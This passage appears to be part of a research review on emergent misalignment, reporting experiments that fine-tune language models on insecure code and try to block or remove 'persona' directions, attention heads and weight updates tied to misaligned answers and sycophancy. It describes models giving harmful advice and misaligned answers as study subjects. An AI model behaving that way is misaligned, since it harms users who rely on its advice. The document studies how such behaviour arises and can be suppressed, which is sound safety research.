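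Fine-tuning changed seven kinds of matrix in the hidden-state experiment, but only the two kinds that write to the residual stream in the weight experiment. Nadaf therefore compares each intervention with its own control. The mismatch probably doesn't explain why the weight projection failed, since training more matrices would offer even more ways around the projection. But it prevents a clean comparison of how much each intervention impaired learning of the narrow lesson.

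In another run, Nadaf let the two kinds of matrix learn only along the persona directions. The model then gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time and followed the narrow lesson at a rate of 0.507. Writing along these directions seems enough to partly produce both behaviours, although the blocked run shows that neither requires it.

Editing the weights after training didn't help either. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the update's size in already misaligned models, and subtracting it didn't selectively reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model's writing matrices, but injecting the persona into its hidden states still brought the behaviour back at the original dose. About 97% of the persona subspace had formed again inside the directions he removed.

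### The case for partial separability

These results don't show that alignment is spread evenly over the model. Replacing five of 576 attention heads removed most of the misalignment in two of Haseeb and Tahir's three models. In Nadaf's model, four directions out of 5,120 had a decisive effect. In the sycophancy transplant, five layers accounted for most of the reduction. Anyone who claims that safety is "entangled" with everything else would have to explain why such small interventions work when random ones of the same kind don't.

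Nadaf had limited success in weight space too. He built a set of eight directions from the weight updates of already misaligned models, rather than from hidden states, and prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights along them. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, measured as a difference in log-probability, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The effect is small and statistically borderline when one counts prompts rather than individual test items, and the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50 on a similar scale, while the random constraint left it almost unchanged.

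That loss suggests that the directions may be fairly specific to representing bad characters, and that the model uses them to give harmful advice, generalise it to other topics and write a convincing villain. If so, a developer could separate these behaviours from arithmetic but not from each other. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks show a similar pattern, with strong dissociations between unrelated tasks and almost none between tasks that share a computation.

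The view that near-orthogonal updates indicate separate functions is consistent with misaligned models sharing subspaces and heads, because similar behaviours should have similar updates. It can also treat the overlaps Ponkshe and colleagues found as a sign that safety and usefulness are not separate, since inferring entanglement from overlap relies on the same link between geometry and function as inferring separation from orthogonality. The view fits poorly with the motion and colour networks, which didn't need their near-orthogonal axes, and with the finding that blocking weight gradients left misalignment intact.

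Harmful and useful training can share strong directions without sharing a purpose, so measures of overlap need baselines from harmless training. Nadaf computed the cosine between the first training step on insecure code and the direction in weight space that most increases a preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It was 0.019, about 6,600 times the value for a random direction, but the first step on harmless chat had a higher cosine, 0.023. Only the comparison with the same code in an educational setting showed an effect of intent, which was about 7% of the shared value. Such baselines matter less for the head replacements and the hidden-state projection, where the random controls had little or no effect.

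Comparing updates by their effect on outputs fits the failed weight projection best, because it accounts for what the frozen layers do with an update. It also has some direct support. Nadaf's first-step measure, which predicts how training will change the preference for misaligned answers, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured across groups of prompts during training. However, the prediction mostly captured how easily each group's preference moves under any fine-tuning. It also didn't forecast behaviour. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.
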